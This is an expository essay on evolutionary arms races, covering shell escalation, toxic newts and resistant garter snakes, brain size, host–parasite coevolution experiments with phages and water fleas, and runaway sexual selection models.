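The best-known fossil evidence for escalation comes from the paleontologist Geerat Vermeij, who reported in *The Mesozoic marine revolution* (1977) that later sea snails included sturdy forms unknown earlier. Until the Triassic, which ended about 200 million years ago, many snails had loosely coiled or flat-coiled shells with wide openings and little ornament. From the Jurassic onward, snails with tighter coils, narrower openings and prominent spines increasingly replaced them, according to *A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans*. These features make a shell harder to crush.

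Living animals show a similar pattern. Crabs have stronger claws and snails have thicker shells in the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans than in the western Atlantic. In *A Historical Conspiracy* (2011), Vermeij adds that some snails have a tightly fitting door that closes the shell behind them, or a surface too slippery to grip easily.

In *The Jurassic and Its Place in the History of Escalation* (2005), Vermeij describes escalation as adaptation driven by enemies in general, including competitors, predators and disease. A snail species may evolve a thicker shell in response to several kinds of crab and fish. A crab that eats many kinds of prey may need strong claws mainly to fight other crabs. Shells and claws can therefore both get stronger over millions of years without tight pairwise coevolution, in which each improvement in one species selects for a change in the other.

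The timing does not suggest one continuous race either. Vermeij (2011) counts at least seven drawn-out increases in predation and related pressures over the history of animal life. One began about 100 million years ago and brought 19 important innovations related to competition and predation. Petsios, Portell and colleagues (2021), in *An asynchronous Mesozoic marine revolution*, found that predators that drill through shells intensified their attacks on sea urchins later, after the Mesozoic had ended. Outside conditions probably mattered too. Vermeij suggested that the breakup of the continents, broad climate belts and a growing supply of shelled prey may have helped shell-breaking predators evolve.

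### Toxic newts and resistant snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, which live in western North America, carry tetrodotoxin in their skin. This poison stops nerve and muscle cells from firing by blocking the channels that let sodium in. Some newts contain up to 14 mg, enough to kill 10–20 people. Common garter snakes eat the newts in places where the snakes have evolved resistance to the poison.

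In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) compared newts and snakes at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the toxin in the newts' skin. For the snakes' resistance, they used earlier experiments in which researchers timed snakes on a racetrack before and after injecting them with the toxin. Snakes were generally more resistant where newts were more toxic, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

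They then asked whether the toxin still made a difference in each place. They counted the snakes as ahead if a typical snake could eat any local newt and still crawl at more than 85% of its normal speed, and the newts as ahead if every local newt would slow it to less than 15%. Snakes were ahead in ten places and newts in none.

In six of these ten places, the newts had little or no toxin and the snakes had about as much resistance as their ancestors, so the race had probably never started. In the other four, in the San Francisco Bay Area and the Sierra Nevada, the newts were moderately to highly toxic, but the snakes had become so resistant that the toxin no longer mattered. Hanifin and colleagues infer that snakes escaped the race in this way once or possibly twice.

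The life-dinner principle would predict the opposite, but here the predator also risks its life. A snake that eats the wrong newt may die, and the newt may survive if the snake becomes paralyzed.

The snakes' escape required only a few genetic changes. Hague, Toledo and colleagues put different versions of the snakes' muscle sodium channel into frog eggs and measured how much toxin it took to block half of the channels (*Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability*, 2018). Blocking a version from California with four changed amino acids took 260 times as much toxin as blocking the original, while a version with one of these changes took only 1.3 times as much.

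The resistant channel also works less well. Young Californian snakes with the four changes crawled more slowly than those with the original channel, though Hague and colleagues found no such slowing with the less resistant versions in the Pacific Northwest. del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, found that making the same four changes in a rat channel cut the current through each channel by about 54%. Muscles from resistant snakes twitched with about a fifth of the usual force. A slower snake is presumably easier for a bird to catch, so snakes may do better without this resistance where newts are harmless. Such drawbacks can change the course of other races too. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, describes contests between bacteria and viruses that went from escalation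 to fluctuation as the drawbacks grew.

It is less clear that the newts have evolved in response to the snakes. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, studied both species at nine sites along the coast of Washington and Oregon. The newts' toxicity accounted for about half of the variation in snake resistance, as expected if snakes were adapting to local newts. But genetic differences between newt populations accounted for 81.5% of the variation in toxicity, and snake resistance explained almost no additional variation in that analysis. Neighboring newt populations may be similarly toxic largely because they interbreed, regardless of how resistant the local snakes are.

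Nine sites is a small sample, and because climate and genetic differences both change from north to south, their effects are hard to separate. Hague and colleagues still think an arms race produced the newts' extreme toxicity in central Oregon. But according to *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts*, this toxicity builds on a milder form that evolved about 30 million years ago. Even in this textbook case, a match between newt toxicity and snake resistance does not by itself show that each species drove the other's evolution.

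### Predators, prey and brain size

An arms race between predators and prey could select for intelligence in both. The psychologist Harry Jerison argued in *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973) that the fossil record of mammals shows such a race. He estimated brain sizes from casts of the insides of skulls and compared carnivores with hoofed mammals over about the past 65 million years. Relative brain size rose in both groups, and the carnivores stayed ahead. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if cleverer prey selected for cleverer predators and vice versa.

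Later fossil studies fit a general arms race less well. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues, in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), found that mammals' relative brain size at first fell after the dinosaurs died out, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. It rose only later, in several groups independently. They suggest that competition increased as habitats filled up, and this could have been competition between rivals for food as much as between predators and prey. John Finarelli and John Flynn, in *Brain-size evolution and sociality in Carnivora* (2009), examined 289 species of carnivores, 125 of them known only from fossils. Relative brain size rose in some lineages, fell in others, and barely changed in many for much of their history. A general race between carnivores and their prey should have produced a more widespread trend.

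Experiments can show whether a larger brain helps an animal escape, which fossils cannot. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013), they reported a difference of about 9% in relative brain size after two generations. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning to tell quantities apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

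The researchers then put large-brained and small-brained guppies together in six artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors every week for five months. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015) reported that survival was 13.5% higher among large-brained females than among small-brained ones. Brain size made no detectable difference to survival among males. The large-brained males were more colorful, which may have made them easier for the cichlids to spot and canceled out any benefit of a larger brain.

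A larger brain can therefore help female guppies survive predators, but these two results alone don't show whether the extra survival makes up for the smaller broods. The experiment also didn't produce an arms race, because the researchers chose which guppies bred and the cichlids did not evolve in response.

Wild fish do not consistently have larger brains where predators are more dangerous. Matthew Walsh and colleagues, in *Predator-driven brain size evolution in natural populations of Trinidadian killifish* (2016), compared fish from streams with and without predators after raising them for two generations in the laboratory. Males from the streams with predators had smaller brains, while females showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that fast learning is more useful in safer places. A fish likely to die young has less time to use what it learns, and may do better to grow quickly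 and breed early.

### When thinking is the cheapest counter-move

Of the changes that mutations supply, selection favors those that give an animal the greatest net benefit. A garter snake could avoid tetrodotoxin by learning which newts to leave alone, but it would lose those meals. Four changes to one protein let it eat the newts instead. A snail would need far better senses and faster movement before cleverness helped it much against a crab, whereas a slightly thicker shell helps immediately. An arms race therefore explains intelligence only where better thinking gives a greater net benefit than the available alternatives.

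Contests between members of the same species may satisfy this condition more often. A predator and its prey may meet only once, and prey that make a mistake seldom survive to learn from it. Monkeys in a troop meet the same rivals every day, usually survive their defeats, and can use what they learned at the next encounter. Their rivals can also change tactics within minutes. No fixed trait protects a monkey against a companion that has just learned to pretend to leave, whereas armor that stops one crab will stop similar crabs for generations.

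The rare-enemy problem is also smaller within a group, because every member has rivals. Snakes could escape their arms race because a resistance mutation helped only snakes, but in a troop, a gene for better social judgment spreads to the rivals too, which keeps Humphrey's loop going.

Competition within a species does not always favor intelligence, though. Where males settle disputes by fighting, larger or better-armed males may win more often than better planners. Intelligence helps more when weaker animals can form alliances against a stronger one, as chimpanzees do, or when success depends on knowing whom to trust. Even then, a simple rule such as "stay close to the strongest ally" may work nearly as well as careful reasoning and require much less brain tissue.

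## Whether arms races keep escalating or go in cycles

Humphrey's loop requires each generation of monkeys to be better at outwitting others than the one before. If the same tricks just become common and then rare again in cycles, the monkeys can keep evolving indefinitely without becoming any cleverer.

Biologists can revive some small organisms after years in a freezer or in mud and test them against present-day ones. They can't do this with extinct monkeys, so the best evidence on whether arms races escalate comes from parasites and their hosts.

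### Change that looks like standing still

Suppose a parasite infects 60% of the hosts it meets, and its descendants still infect 60% a hundred generations later. Perhaps neither side has evolved. Under arms-race dynamics, both sides may have improved equally, in which case the new parasites would infect nearly all the old hosts. Under fluctuating-selection dynamics, different types of host and parasite may have become common without either side getting better overall. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, point out that tests pairing hosts and parasites from the same time will often show little change, because a new defense in one species soon meets a counter-adaptation in the other.

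A population playing rock-paper-scissors can change a lot without improving. Suppose every player always makes the same move, plays random opponents, and scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each move's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by one plus its average score. If 60% of players play rock and 20% each play paper and scissors, paper scores an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so its share grows to 20% × 1.4 = 28%. Scissors falls to 12%, and rock stays at 60% for now.

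| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| 8 | 1% | 32% | 67% |

Generation 4 would beat generation 0 by an average of 0.26 points per game, and generation 8 would beat generation 4 by 0.41, but generation 8 would lose to generation 0 by 0.14. Anyone who compared each generation only with its recent predecessors would see steady progress. By generation 8, rock has nearly disappeared, but it is about to spread again because most of its opponents are now scissors.

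### Gene-for-gene and matching alleles

Whether a contest escalates depends partly on how the two sides' genes interact. In the gene-for-gene model, which grew out of Harold Flor's work on flax and a fungus that attacks it, a host resists a parasite if it has at least one resistance gene that the parasite cannot counter.

With two possible resistance genes, a host can have neither, only the first, only the second, or both. The original parasite cannot counter either gene, so it can infect only hosts with neither. If hosts with the first gene take over, a parasite that can counter this gene will spread. Hosts then gain the second gene, and parasites gain a counter to that too. The final parasite can infect all four types of host. Each side has added to what it already had, so later forms beat earlier ones. The race then ends unless a third resistance gene appears.

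In the matching-alleles model, a parasite can infect only the type of host that it fits exactly. (Alleles are different versions of a gene.) Say that 80% of hosts are type A and 20% are type B. Parasites that fit A can infect 80% of the hosts they meet, while those that fit B can infect only 20%, so parasites that fit A spread. Once they make up 90% of parasites, type-A hosts are vulnerable in 90% of encounters and type-B hosts in only 10%, so B becomes common. If B reaches 80% before the parasites change, only 26% of encounters can lead to infection (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and parasites that fit B have the advantage. This cycle can continue indefinitely, but no parasite will ever infect more than one type of host.

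Dennehy notes that these models are probably two ends of a continuum. Gene-for-gene contests can also fluctuate if being a generalist has drawbacks. Suppose a resistance gene slows a bacterium's growth by 5%. The gene is worth having while it saves more than 5% of bacteria from parasites. But as resistance spreads, parasites may become so rare that the gene saves only 2%. Bacteria without it then do better, and average resistance falls until parasites become common again.

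### Pitting organisms against their past and future

A time-shift experiment tests organisms against opponents from their own past, present and future. Under arms-race dynamics, parasites from the future should infect today's hosts best and parasites from the past worst, and the difference should grow with the time separating parasite and host. Under fluctuating-selection dynamics, infection success should rise and fall as that time increases.

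The interval has to be long enough. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (2008), show this with a model in which the frequencies of host and parasite types follow regular waves. If researchers sample a single generation of each, the average share of hosts that a parasite can infect is

1/2 + *AA′* cos(*C* − 2π*D*/*T*)

where *A* and *A′* are the heights of the host and parasite waves, *T* is the length of a cycle, *C* is how far the parasites lag behind the hosts (as an angle), and *D* is how far in the future the parasites come from. For example, suppose that a cycle lasts 40 generations, the parasites lag by five, and both waves have a height of 0.3.

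| Where the parasites come from | Share of hosts they can infect |
|---|---|
| 5 generations in the past | 50% |
| The present | 56% |
| 5 generations in the future | 59% |
| 25 generations in the future | 41% |

The first three rows look like an arms race, and the cycle appears only in the last row. Developers of learning programs can run the same kind of test if they save old copies of an agent.

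### Races between bacteria and viruses

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, are convenient for this work because they and their hosts reproduce quickly and survive freezing. Researchers grow the two together in broth, regularly move a small sample to fresh broth, and freeze some of the rest.

Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey (2002) ran the first long time-shift experiment of this kind, using the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called φ2. They compared bacteria and phages up to 30 transfers apart, or roughly 200 bacterial generations. Phages from the future infected the bacteria better than contemporary phages did, and phages from the past did worse. Gandon and colleagues conclude that the results fit an arms race.

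The race slowed in a longer experiment with the same bacterium and phage. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, followed the two for about 60 rounds of growth. Resistance and infectivity rose at first but then leveled off, while selection continued to favor different types at different times. Hall and colleagues think that the drawbacks of being able to infect or resist many types grew as the race went on. A shortage of useful mutations does not seem to have been the reason. According to Dennehy, some populations contained phages that could infect every bacterium tested, or bacteria that could resist every phage, but these types did not take over.

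Other arms races stopped early. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (2014) reviews early experiments with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, most of which ended after half a cycle to one and a half cycles of defense and counter-defense. The bacteria changed the surface molecule that the phage attached to, and the phage could not adapt. Bacteria can break or lose such a molecule in many ways, but a phage has far fewer ways to become able to attach to a different one. Dennehy cites an estimate that a suitable phage mutant would take more than seven years to appear in one such laboratory culture.

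Some contests combine features of escalation and cycling. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) describes "leapfrog" dynamics, in which resistance and infectivity keep rising, but the next winner often descends from a rare older lineage instead of the dominant one. The genes appear to fluctuate while performance escalates, so researchers who had only the genetic data could mistake escalation for a cycle.

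### Water fleas from the bottom of a pond

The water flea *Daphnia magna* lays dormant eggs that can hatch decades later, and the spores of its bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa* survive in the same mud. For *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of mud from a Belgian pond and cut them into 2 cm slices, each covering about two to four years. The oldest slice was up to 39 years old. The researchers hatched water fleas from each slice and exposed them to parasites from the older slice below, the same slice, and the newer slice above.

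Parasites from the same slice as the water fleas infected 65% of them on average, compared with 55% for parasites from the past and 57% for parasites from the future. This pattern fits fluctuating selection, since in an arms race the future parasites should have done best. Decaestecker and colleagues also simulated a matching-alleles contest. When they averaged the results over about as many generations as a slice contained, contemporary parasites again did best. Gandon and colleagues infer that the parasites were adapting quickly, staying less than a quarter of a cycle behind the water fleas.

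The differences are modest, and one of the two experiments did not show the peak clearly, possibly because it used only one parasite sample per slice. One trait can fluctuate while another keeps increasing. Over the years, the parasites did not get better at infecting hosts from their own time, but they produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more.

The two sides of a contest can also show different patterns. Koskella and Parr tested 768 bacterial samples from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees against phages collected over four months. The bacteria resisted phages from earlier in the season better than phages from their own time, no matter how much earlier those phages were collected, as expected in an arms race. In earlier work on the same trees, phages infected bacteria from the recent past best and bacteria from four months before less well, which looks more like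 fluctuation. The leaves contain many bacterial species, so some of the change may have come from one species replacing another.

### What keeps a race going

Experiments suggest that an arms race is more likely to escalate if opponents meet often, resources are plentiful, generalists give up little fitness for their abilities, and new generalist types can still evolve.

Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, varied how often *P. fluorescens* and its phage met. Six populations evolved for two weeks in each of three treatments, which were undisturbed trays of compost, trays of compost stirred once a day, and bottles of soil and water shaken continually. In the trays, bacterial resistance peaked when the bacteria and phages came from the same day, which indicates fluctuation. In the shaken bottles, both resistance and infectivity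 increased over time.

Resisting many kinds of phage gains a bacterium little if it rarely meets phages, but becomes valuable if it meets them constantly. Phages then need to infect a broader range of bacteria. In a simulation by Gómez and colleagues, mixing likewise pushed the hosts toward an arms race, but only when infection was otherwise fairly unlikely. When infection was likely, the hosts escalated with or without mixing.

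Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, varied the food supply instead. They grew six populations of the same bacterium and phage in rich broth and six in broth with a tenth of the nutrients, for 24 days. For each population, they tested each of 120 bacterial samples against each of 120 phage samples. Five of the six populations in rich broth showed an arms race, but only two of the six in poor broth did. In three of the others, generalists evolved, but types with narrower abilities often outcompeted them, so resistance and infectivity rose and fell.

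More food makes resistance less of a drawback for a bacterium. It also supports larger populations, so bacteria and phages meet more often. In a model by Lopez Pascua and colleagues, either effect alone could turn fluctuation into an arms race. Even then, the race ended once both sides reached the greatest range the model allowed. Food had no such effect in soil. When Gómez and colleagues added nutrients to their trays, the bacteria became more numerous but the phages became rarer, and the fluctuation continued. Gómez and colleagues suggest that encounters did not increase enough to start an arms race.

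The drawbacks of a defense depend on which part of the body it changes. Jdeed and colleagues describe experiments in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* evolved with different phages. Some phages attach to pili, hair-like structures that help the bacterium move. Bacteria can escape these phages by losing their pili, but then they move less well. These contests fluctuated, while contests with phages that attach to another surface molecule escalated.

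Environmental stability may matter too. In *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* (2013), Harrison, Laine and colleagues alternated *P. fluorescens* and its phage between nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor broth. Rapid switching held back the arms race because new types had less chance to take over before conditions changed.

### Adding more rivals

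More varied opponents can limit an arms race. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) exposed the bacterium *P. fluorescens* to one of two closely related phages or to both together, with 12 populations in each treatment. Either phage alone led to an arms race over 12 days. With both present, the bacteria quickly evolved high resistance but then stopped improving, while the phages kept getting better at infecting them. Castledine and colleagues suggest that the bacteria could not resist both phages with the same mutations, or that doing so would have slowed their growth too much.

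By contrast, Jdeed and colleagues report that exposing *P. aeruginosa* to five phages at once turned fluctuation into an arms race, apparently by putting more pressure on the bacteria to evolve resistance. More opponents can therefore speed up a race or leave one side unable to respond, depending on whether a workable general defense exists.

Other species can also weaken an arms race. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* (2025) reports an experiment with the bacterium *Ochrobactrum* and its phage. When the two evolved without other species, 54% of the bacteria tested could resist the original phage by week two. When other bacterial species were present, resistance did not appear until week six, and then in only 4% of those tested. Most laboratory experiments leave out such complications, so they may make arms races look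 more common than they are in nature.

### From microbes to minds

These experiments show that an arms race between the same two species can escalate under some conditions and fluctuate under others. They can't show which is more likely when monkeys try to outwit each other. A phage has to attach to a molecule on a cell's surface, and a few mutations can determine whether it succeeds. Social intelligence depends on many genes and on learning. Monkeys can pick up and abandon tricks within a lifetime, so their tactics could go in cycles even if their brains don't evolve.

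Monkeys in a troop meet constantly, which should favor escalation. But where food is scarce, selection may favor smaller brains, which need less energy, even if cleverer monkeys win more contests. Food supply could therefore determine how far a social arms race goes, even when the animals' intelligence evolved for competing with each other rather than for finding food.

The outcome also depends on whether better thinking works against many tactics or only a few. If a monkey has learned only to ignore one companion's false alarms, its skill loses value when that trick goes out of use. A monkey that can work out what its rivals have seen can deal with old and new tricks, much like a gene-for-gene generalist. Humphrey's argument requires this broader ability.

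A generalist produced by an arms race may be effective only against opponents from that race. Jdeed and colleagues describe a test of φ2 phages that had evolved alongside *P. fluorescens* and could infect a wider range of the bacterium's descendants than the original phage. None could infect any of 150 other strains of the same species. Likewise, an animal or a program that beats all its ancestors may be no better at anything else. A time-shift experiment would not reveal this, because it measures progress only against opponents from the same arms race.

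Cycles alone cannot explain the growth of the human brain. An arms race could have caused it, but so could growing knowledge or better food. Most of the laboratory contests lasted less than 30 days, and the race between *P. fluorescens* and its phage slowed when researchers let it run longer. If human ancestors kept up a social arms race for millions of years, something like richer food or shared child care must have kept the drawbacks of a larger brain from stopping it.

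## Sexual selection and contests decided by an audience

An arms race can keep escalating without producing anything useful outside the contest. The peacock's train takes energy to grow, makes flying harder and exposes the bird to predators. Peacocks have it because peahens prefer to mate with males with impressive trains.

Charles Darwin used the term sexual selection for selection that arises from differences in mating success. Males may fight each other for access to females, or females may choose among males. Females that choose act as an audience, and a male wins by appealing to them more than his rivals do. The traits that win therefore depend on the females' preferences, which can also evolve.

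### Fisher's runaway

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out how an ornament and the preference for it could reinforce each other. Suppose tail length and the preference for long tails are both partly heritable. Females with the preference mate with long-tailed males, so their offspring tend to inherit genes for both. Only sons grow the tails and only daughters choose mates, but both sexes carry both kinds of genes. The two traits become genetically correlated, so when long-tailed males have more offspring, the preference spreads too, even if it doesn't benefit the females that have it. As the preference spreads, long tails become a greater advantage.

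Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection* quotes Fisher's 1930 account, in which ornament and preference advance "with ever increasing speed" because each step is proportional to the development already reached. Fisher expected this to stop eventually. Long tails might kill enough males to offset the mating advantage they gave, or males might become so scarce that even plain ones found mates.

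Humphrey's loop is also self-reinforcing, but it requires animals to get better at predicting each other, while Fisher's loop works with any heritable trait that females can perceive.

### Lande's equations

Russell Lande showed in 1981 that a runaway was mathematically possible. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, set out his model. Let *z̄* be the average tail length of males, *ȳ* the average tail length that females prefer, and *θ* the length that is best for survival. The strength of selection on tail length is

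*β* = [*ȳ*/*α* − (1 + 1/*α*)*z̄* + *θ*] / *ω*²

where *α* = *ν*²/*ω*². A large *ω* means that a male can differ a lot from the best length without much danger, and a large *ν* means that females tolerate males that differ from their ideal. So *α* is small when females are choosy and natural selection is weak. In each generation, the averages change by

Δ*z̄* = ½*Gβ*

Δ*ȳ* = ½*Bβ*

where *G* is the genetic variance in tail length and *B* is the genetic covariance between tail length and preference. The halves appear because selection acts only on males. Nothing selects directly on the preference, since every female mates and her choice does not affect how many young she has. The preference changes only because *B* links it to tail length.

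Change stops when *β* is zero, which happens anywhere on the line

*ȳ* = (1 + *α*)*z̄* − *αθ*

On this line of equilibria, the mating advantage of a longer tail exactly offsets the danger. If *B*/*G* is less than 1 + *α*, a population that starts off the line moves toward it. If *B*/*G* is greater than 1 + *α*, the preference changes too fast for tails to catch up, and the population runs away from the line.

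For example, if tail length is measured in standard deviations from the best length, then *θ* = 0. With *ω*² = 50 and *ν*² = 10, *α* = 0.2, and a runaway requires *B*/*G* to exceed 1.2. If males start at the best length, females prefer tails one standard deviation longer, and *G* = 0.2, then selection on tail length is (1/0.2)/50 = 0.1, and tails grow by ½ × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations in the first generation. Later changes depend on *B*.

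| Generation | Tail length, *B* = 0.12 | Preference, *B* = 0.12 | Tail length, *B* = 0.32 | Preference, *B* = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 15.9 | 26.4 |

Tails settle about 1.7 units above the best length with the weaker link and grow faster and faster with the stronger one, although in reality the genetic variation would run out or the tails would kill the males. If *B* were zero, the preference would stay at 1 and tails would stop at 0.83, so an audience with a fixed preference produces some exaggeration but no runaway.

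### How often runaways happen

The stronger link in this example may be unrealistic. If the genetic variance in preference is 0.8, the link amounts to a genetic correlation of 0.8 between preference and tail length. In *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, Roff and Fairbairn (2014) simulated females that could inspect only a limited number of males, and the correlation was generally below 0.2. It could approach 1 if females inspected up to 100 males, but in the 20 species for which they found field data, females inspected fewer than five on average. They conclude that rapid runaways are unlikely in nature. The best candidates for one are species whose males gather to display, so that females can compare many of them.

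Lande also assumed that being choosy has no disadvantages for a female, but she may lose time or meet a predator while comparing males. According to CSHL Press' *Evolution of Female Preferences*, even slight selection on the preference moves the population along the line to whatever preference is best for females. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, report that biologists lost interest in runaway selection when early models with such disadvantages seemed to rule it out. Later models allowed it again, and some produced endless cycles in which ornaments grow and shrink, much like the fluctuations between parasites and hosts. Mead and Arnold still think that stable outcomes may be the most common in nature.

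### Honest displays

Females might also prefer a large train because it is a sign of the male's quality. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that ornaments are handicaps. A weak male could not survive with a huge train, so a male that has one must be in good condition. Alan Grafen supported this with a mathematical model in 1990. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes his conclusion that if a trait signals quality, "then it must be a handicap". If Zahavi and Grafen are right, a contest for an audience's approval also rewards the quality behind the display.

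Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, replied that honest signals need not harm the signaler as long as lying would. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its own without harm, but dies if it signals a higher one. An animal of quality 6 does best by signaling 6, because signaling 5 makes it look worse and signaling 7 kills it. Every animal therefore signals its true quality and comes to no harm. The penalty can be milder than death, as long as it rises steeply once a signal exceeds the truth.

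A male sparrow's black bib may come close to being a signal that is honest even though it takes little to produce. Its size indicates how well he fights. Other sparrows can test him by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs are larger than their fighting ability warrants. A peahen can't test a male this way, because his genetic quality shows only in her young, long after she has mated. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that signals will take little to produce where both sides want the same thing or the receiver can check, and will burden the sender elsewhere. They apply this to language, in which a lie takes no more effort than the truth but listeners can punish liars. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's explanation outright.

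Males that fight have good reason to check whether a rival's signals reflect his size. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, modeled males that become less aggressive when an opponent has a larger signal, such as horns or claws. Signals and body size could run away together, but only if large signals reliably came with large bodies. In Lande's model of female choice, by contrast, an ornament can run away even if it indicates nothing about the male except that females like it.

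### Beauty for its own sake

The ornithologist Richard Prum thinks many ornaments are like this. In *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* (2013), he returns to Darwin's suggestion that animals have a "taste for the beautiful" and compares the evolution of ornaments with changes in human art. Prum treats Lande's model as the null hypothesis. He thinks biologists should assume that an ornament is merely attractive until they have evidence that it signals something more. *Darwin Versus Wallace* notes that evolutionary psychologists often start from the opposite assumption.

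The line of equilibria supports Prum's view that tastes can be arbitrary, because no point on it has an advantage in the model. Uyeda and colleagues simulated pairs of populations that started out identical and lived under the same conditions. Chance alone could move the two so far apart on the line that females from one rarely accepted males from the other. This could happen within about a thousand generations, even in populations of 1,000 or more.

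This shows that arbitrary beauty is possible, and Prum's null hypothesis sets the burden of proof but is not itself evidence. Biologists who find no link between an ornament and health may have measured the wrong aspect of health. Finding a link would not rule out runaway selection either, since Mead and Arnold report that it also occurs in models where ornaments indicate good genes.

### Wit as a courtship display

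In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that art, music, humor and much of language evolved through sexual selection, as courtship displays. These abilities seem to go far beyond what survival requires, which makes sense if their main use was to impress mates. Miller also thought they would be hard to fake, because the brain depends on so many genes that harmful mutations would show in a person's wit or storytelling.

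An obvious objection is that peahens lack the peacock's train, while women are as witty and articulate as men. Miller answered that both sexes choose their partners carefully, and that it takes intelligence to judge intelligence. Another objection is that children talk, joke and draw long before they court anyone, and people use language to teach, plan and bargain. The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that music is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, in which case it needs no courtship explanation.

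Direct evidence is limited. *Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms* (Khatib, 2026) describes an experiment in which 204 female students watched videos of 15 men and rated them as possible partners. The women preferred the more intelligent and more creative men, but 15 men are a small sample, and students' ratings of videos don't measure reproductive success among early humans. Another study found that more intelligent men had slightly better semen. The correlations were 0.14 to 0.19, so intelligence accounted for only 2–4% of the variation, and the researchers tested only one sample from each man.

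### Mating and intelligence in flies and birds

Experiments on other animals can test whether competition for mates affects intelligence. Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki removed this competition from some populations of fruit flies by pairing each male with one female for life, and let males compete as usual in others. The experiment ran for about 100 generations (Brooks, 2014, *Can monogamy undermine intelligence?*).

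Males from the monogamous populations still courted successfully when alone with a female but sired fewer young when they had rivals, according to Science News' *Rivalry helps fruit flies maintain brainpower*. Hollis and Kawecki (2014), in *Male cognitive performance declines in the absence of sexual selection*, traced part of the problem to learning. When only one of several females was receptive, males from the competitive populations soon concentrated on her, while the monogamous males kept courting the others. The monogamous males were also worse at learning to avoid an odor that they had experienced with a mechanical shock, but females from the same populations were not.

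This is good evidence that competition for mates can maintain an ability with other uses, because the odor test had nothing to do with courtship. It does not show that competition would keep making flies cleverer. Monogamy removed both male rivalry and female choice, so the experiment also cannot separate their effects.

Satin bowerbirds provide evidence on female choice. Males build structures of sticks, decorate them with blue objects and try hard to remove anything red. Khatib describes a study by Jason Keagy and colleagues, who covered red objects with a barrier and timed how long each male took to remove it. Faster males mated more over two years. But they may have been stronger or more motivated rather than cleverer, and the researchers used only a few tasks. A 2013 study of a related species, the spotted bowerbird, found no correlation between males' performance on such tasks and their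 mating success.

Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to change female budgerigars' preferences directly. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes how they let females choose between two males, then trained the less popular male to open two food containers, one of which took three steps. Each female then watched both males try to open the containers for one minute. Every trained male succeeded and every untrained male failed, and the females then spent more time near the trained males than near their former favorites. The females did not switch when the less popular male ate while the other had no food, or when the successful problem-solvers were female.

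The males' skill came from training, not from being born cleverer, and the females had no way of knowing this. The experiment shows that a display of skill can attract females, but also that females may be unable to tell general ability from training.

Results from zebra finches are mixed. In *Male foraging efficiency, but not male problem-solving performance, influences female mating preferences* (Chantal, Gibelli and Dubois, 2016), females responded to how efficiently males fed, but not to whether they solved a problem. In *Female zebra finches prefer the songs of males* (Howell, Anderson and Derryberry, 2020), females preferred the songs of males that quickly solved a feeding task, even though they never saw the males solve it. *An integrative measure of cognitive performance, but not individual task performance* found that a male budgerigar's combined score on several tasks predicted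 how many young he raised, but his scores on individual tasks did not. A single puzzle may mostly measure boldness or persistence.

When an audience picks the winner, competition makes competitors better at pleasing it. Competition increases intelligence only if the audience prefers intelligence and can recognize it. Contests for mates can work differently if males win by outmaneuvering each other, as in a model by Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose. Coalition leaders and teachers depend on other people's approval, so audiences probably influenced human evolution outside courtship too.

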